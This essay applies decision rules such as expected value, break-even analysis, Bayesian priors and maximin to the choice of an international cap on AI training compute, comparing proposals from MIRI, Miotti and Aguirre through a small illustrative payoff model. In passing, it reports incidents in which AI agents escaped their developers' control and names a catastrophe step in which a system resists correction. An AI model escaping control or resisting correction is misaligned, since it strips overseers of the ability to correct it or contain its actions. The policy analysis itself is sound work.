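# Minimax Regret and Robust Decision Methods for Choosing an AI Compute Ceiling

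## Setting a training limit without knowing where danger begins

AI systems trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Some researchers and politicians therefore want a compute cap, a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The main proposals are international, since a developer could escape a national cap by moving abroad. The right level for a cap depends on how much computation it takes to train a system too dangerous to build, and nobody knows how much that is.

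Decision theorists have developed rules for similar choices in other fields, such as climate policy. The textbook method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total, but this works only if the parties have probabilities they can believe. Without them, a decision maker can use maximin and pick the option with the best worst-case outcome, or use minimax regret and pick the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Info-gap analysis measures how wrong a best guess can be before each option's outcome becomes unacceptable. Robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation, involves testing policies across many scenarios and redesigning the ones that fail. Imprecise probability uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. These methods can lead to different ceilings even when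 applied to the same facts.

### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed over a model's entire training. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. People often confuse training compute with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. To reach 10^24 FLOP in a week, a developer would need about 5,300 of them running at full speed.

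Caps are expressed as powers of ten because the quantities are so large, so "cap 25" means a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. Each successive power is one order of magnitude, or ten times, higher. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which is an order of magnitude roughly every twenty months.

The count of training compute is less exact than it looks. Developers first train a model on a large body of data (pre-training) and then refine it with further training (post-training). The recitals of the EU AI Act suggest counting the compute from both stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the total. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Two models with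 the same official count may therefore differ in ability by the equivalent of roughly a tenfold difference in compute, so there is little point in arguing over a cap more precisely than that.

### Thresholds that trigger duties and caps that forbid

Existing laws already set thresholds for training compute. A developer who crosses one takes on legal duties but may keep training, whereas a cap would require the developer to stop. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set reporting duties at 10^26 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a "frontier model".

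Heim and Koessler defend the milder use. They would use compute only as a first filter, because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do and a rougher one for the harm it might cause. Regulators would look closely at models above the line, and the safeguards required for each model would depend on what they find. MIRI agrees that limits on capability itself would be better, but objects that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain, whereas a FLOP limit can be applied before training starts.

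Errors also have different consequences in the two uses. If the EU's threshold is too low, some harmless models get unnecessary evaluations. A cap that is too low prevents useful systems from being built, and one that is too high may allow a catastrophe. The legal thresholds are therefore poor evidence of where a cap should go. The reader who listed them for MIRI suspected that legislators had based them on political feasibility rather than a safety analysis, and the MIRI team replied that it had tried to supply that analysis.

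### The ceilings on offer

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote an early draft titled *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It set a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP, above which states would prohibit developing, possessing or using AI systems for civilian or military purposes. Between a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and that ceiling, developers would have to show that they were following appropriate safeguards. Miotti describes both numbers as imperfect proxies and expects dangerous systems to need less compute as methods improve, so the draft provides for a conference at least once a year to review the thresholds. An international agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superhuman systems safely.

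MIRI's Technical Governance Team has since written a much fuller treaty around the same ceiling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three limits:

- States would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- They would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so a company could not take one of today's large models and improve it with another large run.
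- Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list.

The ceiling is well below current practice. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement reports that developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

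MIRI explains in its essay on the thresholds that it chose these numbers to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. A limit that is too low leaves a great deal of value unused, and one that is too high is very dangerous. MIRI writes that "nobody knows" where "too high" begins.

MIRI explains why scaling laws, which developers use to predict a large model's performance from small experiments, do not show how much compute is dangerous. The laws relate compute to cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss has no practical meaning by itself, so a forecaster must first connect it to scores on some test, and then connect those scores to what the model can do in the world, which is notoriously hard. The laws also hold the training algorithm and data quality fixed, while both are improving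 fast. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt had already frozen algorithms and data, but the people setting the first cap would not have them.

MIRI has two further reasons for choosing a low limit. First, the best current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said that they cannot rule out substantial help to novices seeking biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI has announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Second, MIRI holds that not knowing where danger begins is a reason for caution, as it is for a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead. States would also need perhaps one or two years to bring an agreement into force, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP would yield a more capable model than it does today. A higher limit would be easier to monitor, since inspectors can spot a run on 100,000 chips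 more easily than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. The monitoring line at 10^22 FLOP is partly meant to keep hobbyists from breaking the rules by accident.

These arguments support a low cap, but not 10^24 FLOP in particular. They could equally support 10^23 or 10^25, because they include no rule for how much benefit to give up for a given amount of protection. MIRI itself describes its numbers as best guesses that negotiators should revisit, and says the world would be gambling that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is too little to train a superintelligence.

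Anthony Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, he proposes a hard limit, initially 10^27 FLOP, on the compute that goes into any model's output, and a second limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which a system runs. Developers would report totals of 10^25 FLOP or more. He notes in a footnote that 10^27 FLOP exceeded the compute of any system yet trained, and that a higher or lower limit might be justified as understanding improves. Better algorithms could eventually make a lower limit necessary.

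Aguirre's and MIRI's caps differ partly because they have different purposes. Aguirre wants his to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems could fall below it, and would handle those through strict liability and licensing. MIRI also mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, but it would keep new models below the current frontier as a precaution, because it cannot tell how far beyond the frontier the danger lies. The rest of the difference comes from how they would act under the same uncertainty, and neither proposal includes a rule for choosing between their approaches.

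No government appears to have proposed a cap of this kind. The closest proposal is an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. After that, companies would need a charter to build advanced AI. The 10^25 line would therefore be a temporary cap in one country and then a licensing threshold, which the head of the department could change, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The permanent part of the bill bans superintelligence and contains no FLOP limit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders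 and Casar) defines superintelligence by what a system can do.

The bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won a majority in the November elections, and Wilkins reports that the bill has gained support since, though it is unclear whether moderates will back it. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft that would let a federal judge suspend a model posing an imminent threat of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or of over a billion dollars in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* discusses it alongside the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined further legislation with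 mandatory testing and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams's *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Press accounts of these rival plans mention no ceiling on training compute.

### A small model of the choice

To compare decision rules, this section uses a model simple enough to solve by hand. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of where danger begins, what AI is worth, or how much harm it could do.

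The decision maker chooses a cap, c. Nature, so to speak, has already fixed the danger onset, t, the amount of training compute above which a model would be unacceptably dangerous given the methods of the time. Both are powers of ten, so c = 26 means a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. The decision maker does not know t and refuses to rule out any value from 24 to 29. That interval is the plausible range. The payoff is

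payoff = (c − 24) − 5 × (c − t if c is greater than t, otherwise 0).

The first term is the benefit. Each order of magnitude the cap allows above 10^24 adds one unit, assuming developers train models right up to the cap. The second term is the harm, which is zero if the cap is at or below the onset and rises by five units for each order of magnitude above it. The 5 is the harm ratio, which is the harm per order of magnitude above the onset divided by the benefit per order of magnitude allowed.

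With a cap of 26 and an onset of 25, the benefit is 26 − 24 = 2, the overshoot is one order of magnitude, and the payoff is 2 − 5 = −3. If the onset is 27, the same cap causes no harm and the payoff is 2, one less than with a cap of 27. The lowest payoff in the model is 5 − 25 = −20, which results from the highest cap, 29, and the lowest onset, 24. The table gives the payoffs for all whole-number caps and onsets, though a cap may also fall between whole numbers.

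| Cap | Onset 24 | Onset 25 | Onset 26 | Onset 27 | Onset 28 | Onset 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 | −8 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 27 | −12 | −7 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 28 | −16 | −11 | −6 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| 29 | −20 | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

The payoff in any column rises by one per step down until the cap reaches the onset, then falls by four per step. A decision maker who knew the onset would set the cap exactly there, but the row has to be chosen without knowing the column. The ceiling of Miotti and MIRI corresponds to the first row, which gains and loses nothing relative to 10^24. Aguirre's 10^27 can gain 3 or lose 12.

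The formula assumes that the tenfold step from 10^28 to 10^29 is worth exactly as much as the step from 10^24 to 10^25. It also measures benefit and harm on one scale, and a reader concerned about human extinction may find a ratio of 5 absurdly low. The ratio is easy to change, but the assumed shape of the harm is a more fundamental issue, which a second version of the formula addresses.

In the step variant, crossing the onset causes a fixed loss D, however far the cap exceeds it. The payoff is c − 24 when the cap is at or below the onset, and c − 24 − D when it is above. If D is 10, for illustration, and the onset is 25, a cap of 26 yields 2 − 10 = −8, while a cap of 29 yields 5 − 10 = −5. The larger overshoot comes out better because the damage is the same and the extra benefit still counts. This counterintuitive result follows from the view that the first dangerous system does all the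 possible harm. Scher and colleagues come close to this view when they write that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. The base case suits harms that grow with the power of the system, such as the damage a criminal could do with it. The step variant also supports a cap only if D is large enough, since with D below 5, a cap of 29 would beat a cap of 24 even if the onset were known to be 24.

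### Why past training runs do not settle the lower end

One objection to the plausible range is that experience seems to have ruled out its lower end, where danger begins at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. Developers have trained dozens of models above 10^25 FLOP, and even MIRI, which expects disaster from superintelligence, wrote that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

The objection would succeed if the onset were fixed, but better algorithms will lower it while the cap is in force, which under MIRI's agreement could be decades. If the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, the estimate MIRI cites, the onset drops by an order of magnitude roughly every two years. An onset of 10^27 today would be near 10^25 in four years. The relevant t is the lowest value the onset will reach during the life of the cap, and past runs don't set a lower bound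 on it because they used past methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms, since better algorithms could increase abilities even under a compute limit, but how well such restrictions would work is also unknown.

The safety of past runs is also less certain than the objection assumes. MIRI points out that evaluators often fail to find everything a model can do, and that test results carry over poorly to the real world. In October 2026, the Straits Times article *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* described recent security incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. These incidents do not show that any existing model is past the onset as defined here, but they make it harder to assume that past runs were safe.

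### Enforcement and evasion

The model assumes that everyone obeys the cap. In practice, some developers or states would try to train in secret, and the chance of catching them depends on where the cap is set. Scher and colleagues would let people own as many as 16 Nvidia H100 chips without monitoring. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI thinks inspectors might notice a run that long, but concedes that they probably could not monitor such small clusters reliably. Another reader of MIRI's essay raised the extreme case in which 10^20 FLOP is enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could then do the training in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could enforce a limit that low.

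Leaving enforcement out of the model favors low caps. The table gives a low cap full credit for the harm it is meant to prevent, even though low caps are the easiest for cheats to break. Adding enforcement would lower the payoffs in the top rows wherever the onset of danger is also low. It would change the bottom rows less, because breaking a high cap requires a very large, conspicuous cluster.

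## When a probability for the danger point is not credible

If the decision maker had credible probabilities for the danger point, a few lines of algebra would give the best cap. The algebra also shows which probability the decision maker would need, and a different rule is needed only when that probability is missing.

### The best cap when the probabilities are known

Let F(c) be the probability that the onset lies below the cap c, and suppose the decision maker raises the cap by a hundredth of an order of magnitude. The benefit rises by 0.01 wherever the onset is. If the onset is already below the cap, the harm rises too, by 5 × 0.01, and the chance of that is F(c). On average, then, the increase is worth

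0.01 × (1 − 5 × F(c)).

This is positive when F(c) is below 1/5 and negative when F(c) is above 1/5. The decision maker should therefore raise the cap until the probability that danger begins below it reaches 1/5, which is the benefit per order of magnitude divided by the harm.

A uniform distribution from 24 to 29 treats equal stretches of the plausible range as equally likely to contain the danger point. F(c) is (c − 24)/5, which equals 1/5 at c = 25. A cap of 25 has an expected payoff of 0.5, while caps of 24 and 26 both yield 0 and a cap of 29 yields −7.5. Like the rest of the model, these numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

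The only point of the distribution that affects the best cap is its 20th percentile, so the cap is the same whether the other 80 per cent of the probability is near 26 or near 29. The harm ratio has a large effect. At a ratio of 50, the critical probability is 1/50 and the same uniform distribution gives a cap of 24.1.

In the step variant, crossing the onset causes a fixed loss D, so raising the cap does damage only if the increase carries it across the onset. Under the uniform distribution, each order of magnitude has a 1/5 chance of containing the onset, so raising the cap by one order of magnitude adds 1 to the benefit and an average of D/5 to the loss. The best cap is 24 when D is 10 and 29 when D is 4. A cap in between does as well only when D is exactly 5.

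### Break-even analysis

An analyst who cannot estimate a probability can still calculate the probability at which the decision would flip, then ask whether the true one is likely to be higher or lower. This is break-even analysis, which uses the same formula in reverse. For example, suppose the choice is between caps of 25 and 26, and danger begins at a whole number. The higher cap is worse by 4 if danger begins at 25 or below, and better by 1 if it begins at 26 or above. The two caps are equally good in expectation when the probability that danger begins at 25 or below is 1/5, because 1/5 × 4 = 4/5 × 1.

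Analysts can also use the method to identify a proposal's assumptions. In the illustrative model, Aguirre's 10^27 is the best cap only for someone who puts the chance of danger below that level at one in five. A cap of 10^24, the lowest in the model, is best only if the chance of danger is already at least one in five at that level. At a harm ratio of 1,000, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough.

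In their Harvard working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) consider break-even analysis as one way to appraise AI rules. They think standard cost-benefit analysis suits such rules poorly because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the potential harm is close to existential. They also discuss the precautionary principle and real options. A real-options analyst treats a regulation as an investment that carries the right to delay, expand, revise or abandon it later. Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution but be willing to reopen their decisions as evidence comes in.

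With break-even analysis, the parties only need to judge whether the probability is more than one in five, which is easier than estimating it. If every serious estimate fell on the same side of that threshold, they could decide on that basis. The analysis does not settle the choice when estimates fall on both sides.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, the decision maker can list the possible outcomes and has sound probabilities for them, as with dice or life insurance. Under Knightian uncertainty, the decision maker can list the outcomes but has no sound probabilities for them. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example, and said there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability in such cases.

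Deep uncertainty is broader. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the model that describes how the system works
- the probabilities of its key variables
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The choice of a compute cap involves all of them. The parties lack a probability for the onset, they could reasonably disagree about whether harm grows with the overshoot or arrives all at once, and the harm ratio is partly a value judgement. Usage of "deep uncertainty" varies. *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2013) uses it for what Knight simply called uncertainty.

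Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that with frontier AI nobody can even list the events that need probabilities, because many of the possible harms have neither happened nor been imagined. They call this "radical uncertainty", a term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. The illustrative model avoids listing the harms by combining every danger into one number, t. This makes the choice tractable, but a probability for t would have to cover harms that nobody has yet described.

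### From compute to danger

A credible probability usually rests on a record of similar cases or a model that has passed tests. There is no record of AI systems crossing the onset. Scaling laws, the obvious candidate for a model, predict a system's loss but leave the gap that MIRI described between that loss and what the system can do.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on one scale of ability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within a family of models built the same way, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which is the kind of relationship someone setting a compute ceiling would want.

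But nothing on the scale marks the point where danger begins, and the researchers concede that it is unclear what a score of 3 would mean. To give the scores some meaning, they matched them to the length of tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a task length of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Someone would still have to decide the task length at which a system becomes too dangerous to build.

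### How fast the onset falls

Better algorithms lower the onset while a cap is in force, so a probability distribution for the onset requires a forecast of algorithmic progress. Estimates of past progress already differ widely. The threefold yearly fall that MIRI cites is a 2024 estimate, and MIRI added that the trend appeared much faster in newer data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

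Ho and colleagues' work shows why the range is so wide. They first estimated how much ability a model gains from extra compute when its developer keeps the same training recipe, then attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama. Two implied progress of fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third implied twentyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate was sixfold, with a range from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got ninefold, with a range from three to forty.

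These differences are large compared with the illustrative model's plausible range of five orders of magnitude. The table assumes that each rate stays constant.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for the onset to fall tenfold | Fall in the onset over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 3.9 orders of magnitude |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 8.9 orders of magnitude |

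An onset that started at 10^29 FLOP, the top of the range, would fall below the bottom in under three years at the fastest rate and in more than ten at the slowest.

There may not even be a single rate to estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. The gains from both depend on how much compute a developer uses, so apparently steady progress may largely reflect growing compute budgets. If so, a cap would slow some of the progress that threatens it, and past rates would be a poor guide to progress under a treaty. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose could slow progress further,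 and Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### What experts believe

When data are lacking, analysts often ask experts, but experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports estimates from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, ranging from less than 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) through 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton) to more than 95 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky), a factor of nearly ten thousand. A group of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38 per cent. On the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026, the mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

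None of these people was estimating the danger onset, and they did not all answer the same question. Still, someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe must think the onset lies at an attainable amount of compute, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand may believe that no amount of compute is dangerous by itself.

Forecasts of when AI will outperform people at every economically valuable task come closer to specifying an amount of compute, though danger need not begin at that point. Growiec and Prettner list dates from 2027 to 2047, with the Metaculus median at 2032 in April 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training run would grow about 3,000-fold between 2027 and 2032 alone.

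### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief revised as evidence arrives, can accept all of this and still insist on a probability for the danger point. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that American regulators should assign probabilities in such cases, and calls deep uncertainty incoherent as a concept for practical policy. He builds on Milton Friedman's remark that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. For example, commuters may claim that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they would not take the train if they thought an attack likely, and they still take it.

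Governments, too, cannot avoid betting, since having no cap is also a choice. The break-even calculation shows what probability their choice implies. A government that prefers a cap of 10^25 to every other cap in the illustrative model is acting as if the chance of danger below 10^25 were one in five. If it doesn't state that probability, its choice still implies it, but others will find it harder to criticize.

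The Dutch book argument is meant to show that such implied probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Suppose an official would sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if the onset is below 10^26, and another for 60 cents that pays a dollar if it is not. Anyone who buys both pays 90 cents and is certain to collect a dollar, so the official is certain to lose 10 cents. Only someone whose probabilities add up to one can avoid sure losses like this. Critics answer that a sensible person would refuse to bet on such things. Phillips-Robins replies that a policymaker cannot avoid a policy decision the way a private person can refuse a bet.

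On this view, disagreement among experts does not rule out using probabilities. The Bayesian can average the experts' probabilities. The best cap depends only on the 20th percentile, so the experts need not agree about anything else. Human judgement is biased, but so are the intuitions behind precaution, and Phillips-Robins argues that the remedy for bad estimates is better ones. He does not want regulators to rely on numbers alone, and would also require a plausible case in words where a policy rests on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

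### How a default probability decides the cap

This reply is right that choosing a cap commits the decision maker to something about probability, and that stating it openly invites useful criticism. But a government can infer the probability only after it has settled on a cap, such as 25, so the inference doesn't help one still choosing between 25 and 27. The implied probability also depends on the harm ratio. A cap of 25 implies a probability of one in five at a ratio of 5, and one in fifty at a ratio of 50. The Dutch book argument rules out only probabilities that contradict one another, so it allows both a distribution concentrated near 24 and one concentrated near 29.

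So the number has to come from somewhere else, and without evidence it usually comes from a default. The uniform distribution looks neutral, yet in the illustrative model its details determine the answer:

- Spread evenly over powers of ten from 24 to 29, it gives a cap of 10^25 FLOP.
- If the upper end moves from 29 to 34, the cap rises to 10^26, although nobody has learned anything about where danger begins.
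- Spread evenly over the FLOP count itself, between the original limits of 10^24 and 10^29, it gives a cap of about 2 × 10^28, two thousand times the first answer.

The last result arises because 90% of the FLOP counts below 10^29 lie above 10^28. Powers of ten are a more natural scale for compute, but choosing that scale is a judgement about how to measure ignorance, and no experiment supports it.

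Climate scientists have met the same problem, even with a century of measurements to work with. Heal and Millner reproduce twenty published distributions for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Several studies appear twice, once for each of two starting assumptions, such as a uniform prior and one drawn from experts.

In an example offered only as an illustration, Growiec and Prettner break an AI catastrophe into four uncertain steps. A "radically agnostic" person who assigns 0.5 to each step gets a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe. That figure reflects only the number of steps and how they connect, although it looks like a finding and almost matches the 20 per cent that the PauseAI list gives for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Without the last step, in which a well-behaved system later goes wrong and resists correction, assigning 0.5 to each remaining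 step would give 12.5 per cent.

Averaging the estimates is also arbitrary, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 95 per cent and 0.01 per cent is about 48 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds, which forecasters also use, gives about 4 per cent. If those were two experts' probabilities that danger begins below a proposed cap, the cap would be too high by one method and too low by the other. Someone must also decide how much weight to give each expert. Heal and Millner point out that estimates from climate models are not independent, because researchers fit the models to related data, and that nobody can measure the overlap objectively. AI experts' estimates overlap too, because the experts read the same papers and watch the same systems.

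A Bayesian would normally expect evidence to correct a poor initial estimate. But the decisive evidence about where danger begins would come from training systems near or beyond that point, which the cap exists to prevent. Tests on weaker models can shift the estimate, but their results have to be extrapolated to systems nobody has built. Phillips-Robins, presenting the opposing view, quotes a similar argument from the political theorist Jon Elster: one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

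Decision rules without probabilities still require judgement. Someone has to choose the plausible range of onsets, and minimax regret picks the same cap as expected value would under one particular prior. But these rules require less agreement, because the parties only have to agree on which onsets they won't rule out, not on how likely each one is. Parties who can agree on a little more can use several probability distributions at once.

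## Maximin: judging a limit by its worst outcome

Maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The rule only requires ranking the outcomes, not measuring how far apart they are, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains.

In the illustrative model, whose numbers are not estimates, the worst case for any cap is that danger begins at 24, the bottom of the plausible range. A cap of c then brings a benefit of c − 24 and a harm five times as large, so its worst payoff is

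(c − 24) − 5 × (c − 24) = −4 × (c − 24).

The worst payoff is 0 for a cap of 10^24 FLOP and falls by 4 with each order of magnitude above that, so maximin gives a cap of 10^24 FLOP. For a harm ratio of k, the worst payoff from a cap of 10^c FLOP is (1 − k) × (c − 24). This falls as the cap rises whenever k is greater than 1, so ratios of 1.1 and 1,000 give the same cap. If k is below 1, extra compute does more good than harm even in the worst case, and maximin gives the top of the range, 10^29 FLOP.

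In the step variant, a cap of 24 cannot cross the onset of danger and always has a payoff of 0. Any higher cap c crosses it if danger begins at 24, and the payoff is then c − 24 − D. The loss D is the same for all of these caps, so the best of them is the highest, 29, with a worst payoff of 5 − D. Maximin therefore gives 24 if D is more than 5 and 29 if D is less than 5, and a cap of 29 amounts to no binding cap.

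| Cap | Worst payoff, base case | Worst payoff, step variant, D = 10 | Worst payoff, step variant, D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | −4 | −9 | −3 |
| 26 | −8 | −8 | −2 |
| 27 | −12 | −7 | −1 |
| 28 | −16 | −6 | 0 |
| 29 | −20 | −5 | 1 |

When D is 10, a cap of 25 has a lower worst payoff than a cap of 29. Under maximin, negotiators who failed to agree on 24 would do better to drop the cap than to compromise on 25, because a cap of 25 gives up most of the benefit and does not rule out the worst case.

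Maximin uses very little information. In the base case, extending the top of the range from 29 to 34 raises the best cap under a uniform distribution from 25 to 26 but leaves the maximin cap at 24. The size of the possible gains doesn't matter either. At a harm ratio of 1.1, a cap of 29 could gain 5 or lose 0.5, yet maximin ranks it below a cap that is certain to gain nothing. This is hard to justify as a general decision rule, so most defenders of maximin limit it to special circumstances.

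### Driving through fog towards a cliff

MIRI's comparison with a driver approaching a cliff in fog judges the options by their worst outcomes. Since the driver has almost no idea how far away the cliff is, MIRI writes, the right decision is to "slam on the brakes". Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- Some attainable amount of training compute would produce a catastrophically dangerous system.
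- That amount may be close to what developers use now, and nobody can say how close.
- Developers would not find out in time.
- Crossing the line would be far worse than stopping short of it.

The argument for braking depends more on how little the driver loses by stopping than on the fog. Suppose she learned that there was a 10 per cent chance of a cliff within the next hundred metres. Even with that probability, she would still brake, because stopping would delay her by a few minutes and the fall would kill her. But if she had a dying passenger and the hospital was on the other side of the fog, braking would no longer be obviously right, even though she knew just as much about the cliff.

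Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This argument does not depend on maximin. If a halt would remove the whole risk, expected value also favors it, provided the halt does less than a tenth as much harm as extinction.

The fog argument also doesn't lead to 10^24 FLOP. Someone applying maximin strictly would choose that cap only after ruling out that danger could begin at a lower level, and MIRI doesn't rule this out, since it describes the limit as a gamble. MIRI also worries that too low a limit would waste value, which maximin doesn't take into account. Its position is better described as cautious, with some weight given to that loss.

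### When regulators may use the rule

Some legal scholars explicitly recommend maximin for AI. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits it. He was responding to computer scientists who had argued in the publication AI Snake Oil that estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain to justify regulation. Tokson replies that governments have long acted on risks they could not quantify, such as pandemics and climate change. But he supports California's proposed SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, a far milder measure than a compute cap. He also thinks experts can estimate extinction risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. If those estimates are good enough to act on, a regulator could use expected value instead of maximin.

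In *Maximin* (2020), Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, called the maximin rule in general "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being, but allowed that it is attractive in some circumstances. He examined one of those circumstances, Knightian uncertainty, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024).

Sunstein starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options almost impossible to accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threats must be realistic. In one of his examples, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the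 wrist. Without probabilities, it seems foolhardy to choose A for a possible extra $50.

One objection is that this makes the rule trivial, since anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if they gave up almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein agrees that real cases are rarely so easy. Economists have also objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that risk aversion describes how people respond to known odds, so the objection assumes the probabilities are available. Bayesians argue that choices imply probabilities. He replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but the dogs still face uncertainty.

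The objection he takes most seriously is that such uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often at least put bounds on a probability, and if the bounds are narrow enough, break-even analysis may be enough to decide. He thinks real uncertainty does arise, though, and for those cases he proposes a rough comparison between how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other and what the regulator gives up by avoiding it. For example, suppose allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a regulator who could bear the loss might sensibly allow the technology.

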